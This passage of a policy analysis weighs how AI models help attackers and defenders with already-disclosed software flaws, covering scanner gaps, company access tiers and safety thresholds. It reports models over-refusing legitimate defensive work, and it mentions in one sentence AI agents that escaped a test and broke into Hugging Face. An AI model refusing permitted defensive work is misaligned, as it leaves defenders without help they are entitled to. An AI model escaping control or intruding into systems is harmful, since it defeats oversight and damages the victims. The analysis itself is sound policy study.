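It is harder to tell from an advisory whether an old version is vulnerable, because makers may not test versions they no longer support. A version missing from the list of affected products may still be vulnerable. Many of these old versions are still in use. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the number of systems running the oldest software had barely fallen (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). If a test shows that an old version is vulnerable, the owner often has no update to install and must replace the machine or disconnect it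 from the network.

Penetration testing, in which an owner pays specialists to break in, is the only defensive work that regularly requires a working exploit, because the client wants to know what an intruder could reach once inside. Testers can use Metasploit and other public exploit collections for popular flaws, so they need AI mainly for flaws that have no public exploit.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Looking for flaws in a private program counts as a minimal contribution, writing an exploit for them as a meaningful one, and also finding and attacking targets as near-full automation. Most of the tasks in the table rank no higher than writing an exploit, and none requires the model to choose targets.

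Linder and colleagues weigh what AI adds to the risk against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. Defenders benefit from tests that trigger a flaw harmlessly, and legitimate users often ask for them, but for some flaws such a test is hard to separate from an exploit. If a flaw lets anyone run commands on a server, for example, a test that runs a harmless command already demonstrates nearly everything an attacker needs. An AI company that helps defenders trigger such flaws is, in effect, also helping people exploit them.

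### How good is the information defenders get?

Defenders reproduce known flaws partly because advisories and scanners don't always give them everything they need. The CVE description in Rohlf's test lacked a detail that GPT-4 needed, and Microsoft's label for the SharePoint exploit was misleading. These examples show that published information can be incomplete or wrong, but not how often.

The staff of the US National Vulnerability Database used to fill part of the gap by adding severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, stopped trying to do this for every entry. NIST (2026) reported that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that in early 2026 they were running nearly a third above the previous year. Staff had processed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45%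 more than in any earlier year, but had not cleared a backlog dating from early 2024. NIST now processes the flaws it considers most important first. It moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said of the growing number of reports that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). At the 2025 rate, NIST's staff would process about 3,500 entries a month, but Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August 2026, about three times as many.

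The entries that staff leave unprocessed are mostly for flaws that attackers are not known to use, because the institute has always given priority to those on CISA's list of exploited flaws. This is a sensible way to ration the work, but these are also the flaws that AI could most plausibly help attackers start using. An owner may therefore have the least information about a flaw when its risk changes.

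The institute also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the entry has supplied one. Many of these organisations are software makers scoring their own products, so customers lose an independent check. Bishop Fox (2026), a penetration-testing company, expects the changes to affect smaller security teams most, because larger firms had already begun doing their own analysis.

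Many organisations rely on vulnerability scanners to find known flaws on their machines. Cogent's *The Detection Gap* (2026) found that more than 54% of CVE entries published since January 2025 had no detection signature from three large scanner makers, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7. The median delay between publication and a signature was 2.7 days. Among critical flaws with a known exploit, 62% had an exploit circulating before any scanner could detect the flaw. The analysis covered 69,159 entries and compared their publication dates with the dates of the first working exploit and the first signature (Sng, 2026, *62% of Critical Vulnerabilities Have Exploits Circulating Before Scanners Can Detect Them*).

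Cogent sells vulnerability management software and published these figures alongside a product launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so Security Boulevard (2026) treated them cautiously. The 54% also includes flaws in products that few people run, which a scanner maker may reasonably skip. Cogent's weakest claim is that the average time to a working exploit fell from 125.3 days to 0.5 days in fifteen months. Like the Zero Day Clock's recent figures, Cogent's data do not yet include slow exploits for the newest flaws.

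There is little independent evidence on scanner coverage. In *Vulnerability Coverage*, a thread on Rapid7's customer forum, users list flaws that Rapid7's scanner missed, including one that Tenable already detected. These complaints are too few to measure the gap, but they suggest that Cogent's 54% understates it for an organisation with a single scanner, because Cogent counts a flaw as covered if any of the three makers' scanners detects it.

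Scanners also report many flaws that pose no real risk. Patrowl, another security vendor, classified 93% of a sample of 23,000 findings as false alarms or as impossible to exploit in their real context. If that proportion is typical, a team with 1,000 open findings has about 70 exploitable flaws. If it repairs 100 findings a week in random order, each of those flaws waits 35 days on average. If AI reproduces half of the 70, roughly CVE-GENIE's success rate, and the team repairs those first, the average wait for all 70 falls to about 19 days. At CVE-GENIE's $2.77 per flaw, testing all 1,000 findings would cost less than $3,000.

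The real gain would be smaller, because teams already sort findings by severity, and the CVE-GENIE test did not have to copy anyone's configuration. AI can also mislead a team that trusts it too much, as the imitation devices in the ReproBench test showed. A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is also weak evidence of safety, since a more capable attacker may succeed.

### What happens when models refuse

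*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 legitimate defensive requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

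The refusal rate varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it more difficult to attack, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused 22.7% of requests for vulnerability assessment, the category closest to reproducing a known flaw, and none of the requests to analyse logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the others. Judging by those rates, only about one request in twenty contained such a term, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without one. The models were evidently reacting to more than these terms, and Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests close in meaning to harmful material.

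Students who said they had permission were refused more often, on 21.8% of their requests against 11.6% for the rest. They may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something risky, but a comparison using reworded requests suggests that mentioning it also made refusal more likely. Requests that contained both an attack term and a claim of permission were refused 50% of the time, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

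The study doesn't show how much the refusals hindered the students, who could often rephrase a request or do the work by hand. It also doesn't show how newer models behave. GreyNoise began publishing refusal rates for 46 models in November 2026, along with their scores on 145 problems in writing detection rules and investigating attacks. None of these problems requires a model to reproduce a flaw, so the newer figures don't cover the task that matters most for N-days.

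For current models, the evidence on reproduction consists mainly of complaints. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The agent refused, and Anthropic approved his application for wider access a few days later. Another researcher, Tim Becker, found that Claude Code had begun rejecting exploit work it had accepted days before, according to PiunikaWeb. Some users had to restart their sessions because the agent could reject even a simple follow-up once a conversation contained flagged material.

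The account closest to ordinary work on known flaws is techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), by an engineer who looks after a company's product. When a popular exploit might affect the company's software, the engineer wants to know whether attackers could adapt the public demonstration code to its services. Claude refused to help with this. Another time, the engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements, and the safeguards stopped it after it found a problem with a one-line fix. The engineer objected to the conditions for an exemption, which included providing an identity document and waiting several business days.

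IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti said that Anthropic's Fable model refused even to read a blog post on a security topic, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *«Унизительно»*, describes a researcher who used Chinese models to trace a hidden bug in the Linux kernel after OpenAI's automatic filters blocked the investigation. People whose requests go through have little reason to write about it, so these accounts show what kinds of work the safeguards interrupt but not how often.

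The best-documented case of AI refusing to help defenders involves an attack already under way. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents later turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. To work out what had happened, the staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the staff first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

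Accounts differ on how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, says the switch delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face does not mention a delay. LRQA, a risk management company, suggests that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting AI models for every task and was careless to send data from a live incident to outside providers. Hugging Face lists keeping the data in-house as a benefit of the switch. It advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, though it does not argue against safeguards. Cisco Talos notes that most security teams lack the computers and staff to run one.

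### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, calls the "find, fix, and test loop" the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security (quoted in Willison, 2026). She argues that a model cannot lose this ability without also becoming worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. After the US government restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking it to lift the controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts also feared that AI companies, to avoid punishment, would remove abilities defenders rely on.

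In July, Moussouris added that bugs still exist when safeguards make them harder to find. This is true but applies mainly to unknown flaws, because a known flaw has a fix that an owner can install without reproducing the flaw.

Reproducing a flaw also brings an attacker closer to doing harm, whereas it gives a defender only information, and the defender must still install the update. With median patching times of 43 or 87 days, many organisations already know what to install but are slow to do it. Reproduction helps them if it leads them to patch a dangerous flaw first, shows that a fix has failed, or convinces a manager to interrupt a critical service for the update. An organisation that installs every update within a week gains much less.

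Refusals matter more when a defender has little time. In the PaperCut and BeyondTrust cases, attackers had a working exploit or public demonstration code four days after the advisory. An engineer who applied for wider access on the day of the advisory and waited a few days, as Helton did, might not get it until the attacks were starting. Teams that arrange access beforehand avoid most of that delay.

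Defenders can also share the results. A scanner maker that reproduces a flaw once can write a check for thousands of customers, just as an attacker can use one exploit against thousands of machines. This helps small organisations, many of which never reproduce flaws themselves. If an AI's refusal delays the scanner maker by two days, all its customers may have to wait longer for the check, whereas refusing a single administrator affects one network. The customers benefit only if they run the scan and install the fix.

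Becker argues that refusals hardly hinder serious attackers because they run their own models. The PaperCut attacker did use a Chinese model. But Anthropic reports that criminals and other attackers also misuse its generally available models, so refusals must hinder some of them. Models' weakness at detecting attacks also holds defenders back. The security company Simbian tested 11 leading models on detecting attacks in realistic records, and none passed, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). The same models were good at finding and exploiting flaws. So in April 2026, even a model that never refused would have helped attackers more than defenders at those tasks. The balance may differ for checking fixes, where defenders need a model that is good at triggering flaws.

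Cisco Talos advises security teams to record how often their AI tools refuse requests. If teams also recorded what they did after each refusal and when they installed the fix, they would be able to see how often refusals delayed patching, which cannot be measured from the competition data.

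## Where do AI companies draw the line, and does refusing help matter?

Anthropic and OpenAI let anyone ask about a published flaw and get help fixing it, but they reserve working exploits for approved customers, even when the flaw is already public. Critics are mostly right that refusing is pointless for flaws with public exploit code, roughly one in 25, because an attacker can download the exploit or use another company's model. For many of the others, refusal can delay attackers for months, and the value of that delay depends on how fast owners patch.

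### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and block some of them. When it made its Fable 5 model available worldwide again in 2026, it published the categories these classifiers use, which rank cybersecurity work by how much it helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, data theft, evading security products, sabotage of physical systems | Classifiers block it |
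| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Classifiers block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Classifiers allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing flaws that someone has already identified, installing patches, analysing logs, asking about historical flaws | Classifiers allow it, apart from errors |

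Exploit development is in the high-risk category. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do this work every day, and says legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It decided to block exploit development on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people.

Anthropic also notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit for a known flaw from a public report or a patch, and continues, "For this reason, we block the automatic generation of exploits." It treats publication as a reason for caution, and the June 2026 patch experiments support that view.

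An administrator can still ask what a flaw does and get help repairing it. But Anthropic doesn't define "historical", so it is unclear whether a question about a flaw disclosed last week counts as benign. The four categories also don't mention the harmless trigger that defenders use to check a fix. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so the classifiers block some harmless requests to be surer of stopping dangerous ones. Requests for a trigger probably often fall inside that margin, which would explain some of the complaints from defenders.

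Anthropic's rule for finding software flaws depends on what its model adds to the tools people already have, but its rule for writing exploits does not. Fable 5's classifiers should block a search for flaws only when the model could find flaws that other widely available models cannot, so the rule will permit more as rival models improve. The classifiers should block requests to write an exploit even if a reliable copy is easy to find online.

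There is a practical case for the stricter rule. To apply a counterfactual test to exploits, Anthropic would have to know, for each request, whether working code was already public. Much public code is not a working exploit, so an attacker may gain a lot from a model that supplies a reliable version. But under the stricter rule, the classifiers also refuse many requests where the help would add nothing.

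### Three levels of approval

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of wider access with three. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, describes what each level allows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
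| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Customers need no approval to review code, "patch known issues" or sort security alerts. Reproducing a known flaw to check whether it is real seems to belong under Defense Access, which covers "vulnerability triage and validation". Writing an exploit for the same flaw requires Red Team Access, which independent researchers can't get. Every access level forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

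In the PaperCut and BeyondTrust cases, a decision within two days would have been soon enough for a team that applied on the day of the advisory. A company that wanted its own testers to write an exploit would have waited at least two weeks. It would also have needed evidence of the testers' skill, such as professional certificates, and background checks on its staff.

The rules have changed quickly. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision within seven business days. It also warned that classifiers might interrupt ordinary users who analyse malicious software, although the Fable 5 list counts reverse engineering of such software as benign. The published categories are therefore only a rough guide to which work the classifiers will interrupt.

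Honest applicants can be rejected for reasons unrelated to their work. The earlier version lists an organisation's legal environment, the chance that somebody could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

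Small organisations depend on outside firms for most of this work, but a firm's approval for its own systems doesn't cover its work for clients. The firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells, and Anthropic aims to give each one in about a week. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that an ordinary request to find vulnerabilities in some code may come from a developer who wants to repair it or an attacker who wants to break into somebody's system, and both would use the same words. OpenAI admits that its restrictions had hindered people acting in good faith, and it chose to relax them for customers whose identity it had checked.

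The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Approved customers must accept the Cyber Abuse Policy, which OpenAI summarises on its help page. The policy forbids using the models to compromise a computer system, including dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The summary doesn't distinguish between public and undisclosed flaws. Whether a use is allowed depends on permission and intent, which OpenAI can't observe directly, so it relies on identity checks, legal commitments and monitoring.

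Daybreak has two levels above the standard service. Daybreak Blue covers work such as ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open to approved organisations and, as exceptions, a few individuals. At either level, customers may test only systems that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze".

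OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows how the levels worked in May 2026. In its example, someone asks for a working exploit for React2Shell, the web software flaw disclosed the previous December.

| Request | Model and access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for React2Shell | GPT-5.5, ordinary user | Refuses, and may offer a version scanner, detection rules or a write-up without exploit details |
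| Write an exploit for React2Shell | GPT-5.5, approved user | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server |
| Use the exploit on a live system | GPT-5.5, approved user | Declines, and offers to check the customer's own systems |
| Use the exploit on a live system | GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for selected defenders | Agrees |

The flaw had been public for five months by then, but the ordinary user still got no exploit. The flaw is the same in all four rows, so the answers differ first because of the customer's status and then because of the target. OpenAI chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the models behave this way.

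*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests more demanding than the React2Shell one, such as requests for chains of several exploits or ways past a login system. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue customers, so approval for Blue made almost no difference on this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%.

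Access also depends on how capable the model is. Blue customers get fewer refusals than other customers on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red customers can get the relaxed version. Anthropic made a similar choice when it widened Fable 5's safety margin. As models improve, approved defenders may therefore get less additional access on the latest model than they did on the previous one.

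OpenAI also watches for patterns across requests. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it may temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and sometimes suspends a whole organisation. One question about a CVE entry looks the same from an attacker as from a defender, but APT45 sent thousands, which few customers have a legitimate reason to do. A company that makes vulnerability scanners might need to, so these patterns are useful but imperfect evidence.

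### What decides the answer

| Rule | Whether the flaw is public | Kind of output | Who is asking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary users | Helps with questions and repairs, never with exploits | Decisive | No effect | Little effect |
| Anthropic, approved customers | Not mentioned | Determines the level of approval needed | Decisive | Own systems by default, and critical infrastructure may need the highest level |
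| OpenAI, ordinary users | Not mentioned | Decisive in the React2Shell example | No effect | Customer must have permission |
| OpenAI, approved customers | Not mentioned | Helps determine the level of approval needed | Decisive | Only systems the customer owns, runs or may test |

Both companies consider what the model would produce and who would receive it. Publication of a flaw clearly helps a customer's case only in Anthropic's benign category, which allows repairing and discussing known flaws.

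Rules about which systems a customer may target protect less against the misuse of known flaws than they seem to. A customer who reproduces a flaw on a private test server gets an exploit that may work on every other unpatched copy of the same software. In the React2Shell example, GPT-5.5 withheld only the last step from the approved customer, and an attacker with a list of addresses can take that step with an ordinary program. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained its newest specialist model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This limits the model's own actions but doesn't stop a dishonest customer from misusing the result.

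The companies therefore rely mostly on identity checks, which makes an approved account worth stealing. Both have tightened logins in response. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing, meaning tricks that get people to reveal their passwords, at every level from 15 December.

### Thresholds for whole models

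Besides the access rules for single requests, companies publish safety frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to attacking at scale, for example by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

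Known flaws have no clear place in this scheme. In December 2025 OpenAI explained "High" as the ability to write remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that could exploit every published flaw within a day but never find a new one would not meet the zero-day part of that explanation. It would probably still count as "High" under the 2025 text because, as Xiao and colleagues argue, writing exploits is one of the main obstacles to attacking at scale. It could hardly count as "Critical" unless it also devised new attack strategies.

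The framework also covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm from extra attacks on known flaws would build up slowly across many victims. Based on the central estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, a 10% rise in the yearly cost of cybercrime would be about $50 billion, far below OpenAI's threshold. A model could cause that much extra harm every year without meeting the definition in any single year.

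OpenAI tracks a danger only if nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available around 2021. Free exploit collections such as Metasploit already existed then, so a model that only repeated their contents would add nothing by this standard. Attacks that were cheaper or larger than those tools allowed would count as new.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold does not distinguish between known and unknown flaws. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) comes closest to excluding known ones. Its cyber scenarios include an automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best practice, such as being fully patched, and the automated discovery and use of critical zero-days. A fully patched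 network has no N-days, so a model that only exploited N-days would not bring about either outcome. Meta's most serious rating also depends on whether the model would *uniquely* enable the harm.

The strongest models have been good at both known and unknown flaws, so the omission has mattered less than it might have. OpenAI classes GPT-5.6-Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical". The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at "Critical" until the company has specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

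Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revised framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. The highest rating thus led OpenAI to restrict access to the model rather than withhold it entirely.

### Leaving the skill out of the model

Identity checks don't work for open-weight models because their makers can't see who runs them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still well above its predecessor's 33%.

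The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. A test score is also a poor guide to which skills the model lost. The removal could matter more than the drop in score suggests if the lost points came from writing exploits for hard flaws, and would matter less if they came from easy steps that a person could supply.

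Moonshot's method is the same whatever the flaw, customer or target, so a hospital checking its own servers loses as much help as a criminal does. But the restriction works without monitoring, and it applies to copies people have downloaded since the weights became public on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Unlike Anthropic, which can withdraw a customer's access to Claude at any time, Moonshot can't recall a copy of Kimi.

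### Can attackers simply go elsewhere?

Refusing to help achieves little when a good exploit is already public, as with React2Shell and the flaws that attackers target most. An attacker refused by GPT-5.5 loses a few minutes, but a defender may lose more if they also needed the model to explain why a public exploit fails on a particular configuration.

OpenAI's reports on misuse partly support the objection. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Writing for OpenAI that month, Nimmo (2025) said attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from its models. In a case involving Korean-language malware, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the group involved abilities "beyond what is already publicly available".

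These findings predate the models that can write difficult exploits. They are also ambiguous, because OpenAI studied people who used its models with the safeguards on. Those people may have gained little because the safeguards worked, or because the models could not have helped them anyway.

The PaperCut campaign is the best evidence that attackers can use another company's model if one refuses to help. The attacker relied on a DeepSeek model, so refusals by OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would have made no difference. A stronger model could have saved the attacker only a few hours on the PaperCut flaw.

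But the fact that a weaker model could handle one flaw doesn't show that weaker models can handle the rest. In the June 2026 patch experiments, the restricted Mythos Preview exploited at least 14 flaws that Claude Opus 4.8, the best generally available model tested, did not. OpenAI reports a similar gap between two of its models, which used the same research set-up. GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so with 166, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

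GPT-5.6 Sol failed on at least 782 of those Linux flaws in that test. Some of the gap may come from refusals rather than ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol declines most advanced requests even without OpenAI's outer safeguards. The gap between two specialist models on the standard ExploitGym test was smaller but still large, with GPT-6 Cyber scoring 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scoring 32.1%.

So the objection holds for easy flaws but not, for now, for hard ones. It is uncertain how much harm the hard ones account for. If many attackers already have enough easy targets, as Mosk's figures suggest, withholding hundreds of Linux exploits prevents less harm than their number implies. Groups with particular victims in mind are different, because they need a flaw in software those victims run.

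Attackers' ability to choose a supplier also creates a problem that no company can solve alone. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. Each can truthfully argue that its refusal prevents nothing, because attackers would use one of the other two. If all three act on that argument, attackers get the help, although a joint refusal would have stopped them. Testing marginal risk one company at a time therefore gives the wrong answer whenever the companies would act alike.

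OpenAI's framework partly guards against this. The company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, its safeguards must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic has published no such conditions for its rule on finding flaws, so each improvement in a rival's model could in principle loosen that rule.

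### What a delay of a few months is worth

Neither company expects these abilities to stay scarce. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many suppliers would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, "including open-weight models". When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it warned that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner", according to the Australian trade publication IDM. Restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start.

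The earlier machine-days calculation gives a rough value for that head start. Suppose a flaw has no public exploit and only a restricted model can exploit it. If the model were open to everyone, attackers would have an exploit on the day of the fix. Because it is restricted, they must wait until an open-weight model catches up, *L* days after the restricted model appeared. Owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days.

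For a flaw disclosed just as the restricted model appears, refusal cuts the exposure to 2^(−*L*/*h*) of what it would have been. Flaws disclosed later benefit less, because less of the waiting time is left. For flaws disclosed evenly over the *L* days, the average share of exposure that refusal avoids is

1 − (*h* / (*L* ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)).

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months gives an *L* of about 120 to 210 days. Verizon's and Moody's patching figures give an *h* of 43 or 87.

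| Half of remaining machines patched every | Lag of open-weight models | Machines still unpatched when the lag ends, for a flaw disclosed at its start | Average exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 120 days | 14% | 56% |
| 43 days | 210 days | 3% | 71% |
| 87 days | 120 days | 38% | 36% |
| 87 days | 210 days | 19% | 51% |

For flaws of this kind, refusal would avoid between about a third and about 70% of the exposure. These figures are upper limits because they assume that no attacker can write the exploit by hand, that nobody leaks it, and that no attacker gets into an approved account. They also assume that owners patch steadily. Machines that are never patched will still be vulnerable when the open-weight models arrive, so refusal only delays attacks on them.

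The gain from refusing is also temporary. Once an open-weight model can exploit flaws of a given difficulty, attackers can use it on any new flaw of that difficulty from the day it is disclosed. Refusal then helps only against the exploitation of harder flaws that require a newer restricted model. Faster patching would benefit owners permanently, whichever models attackers had.

Most defenders also missed part of the head start, which began with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that the next version was available in its code-scanning product, with partners' defence tools to follow. Individuals and ordinary security teams could apply for Mythos-class models under Defense Access in October. The Institute estimates that open-weight models may have matched Mythos Preview by then.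 Many defenders may therefore have gained that level of help at about the same time as attackers, although Anthropic's newer Mythos models were stronger.

Defenders can benefit from the delay even without Mythos, because an owner who installs the update during those months is already protected when the attackers' models catch up.

### What companies learn from their customers

Refusing help can make attackers harder to monitor, an effect the exposure figures leave out. When attackers use a company's own models, the company can see what they are working on, as Google did with APT45. It can then suspend the accounts and warn the makers of the affected software. If an attacker switches to a downloaded model, the company can no longer see what they are doing.

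This gives companies a reason to monitor some requests quietly instead of refusing them all immediately, but a warning helps only if it comes before the attack. Monitoring is clearly the better choice for requests for explanations and repairs, which give an attacker little. To choose monitoring over refusal for a finished exploit, a company would have to be confident that it could act within hours.

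The companies could also test how much their refusals achieve. They know which CVE numbers appear in the requests they refuse, and VulnCheck and others record which flaws attackers later exploit. If attackers exploited the flaws named in refused requests as often and as soon as similar flaws that nobody had asked about, that would suggest that refusals did little, or that most of the people refused were defenders. If the attacks came only after a capable open-weight model appeared, refusals would have delayed them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison.
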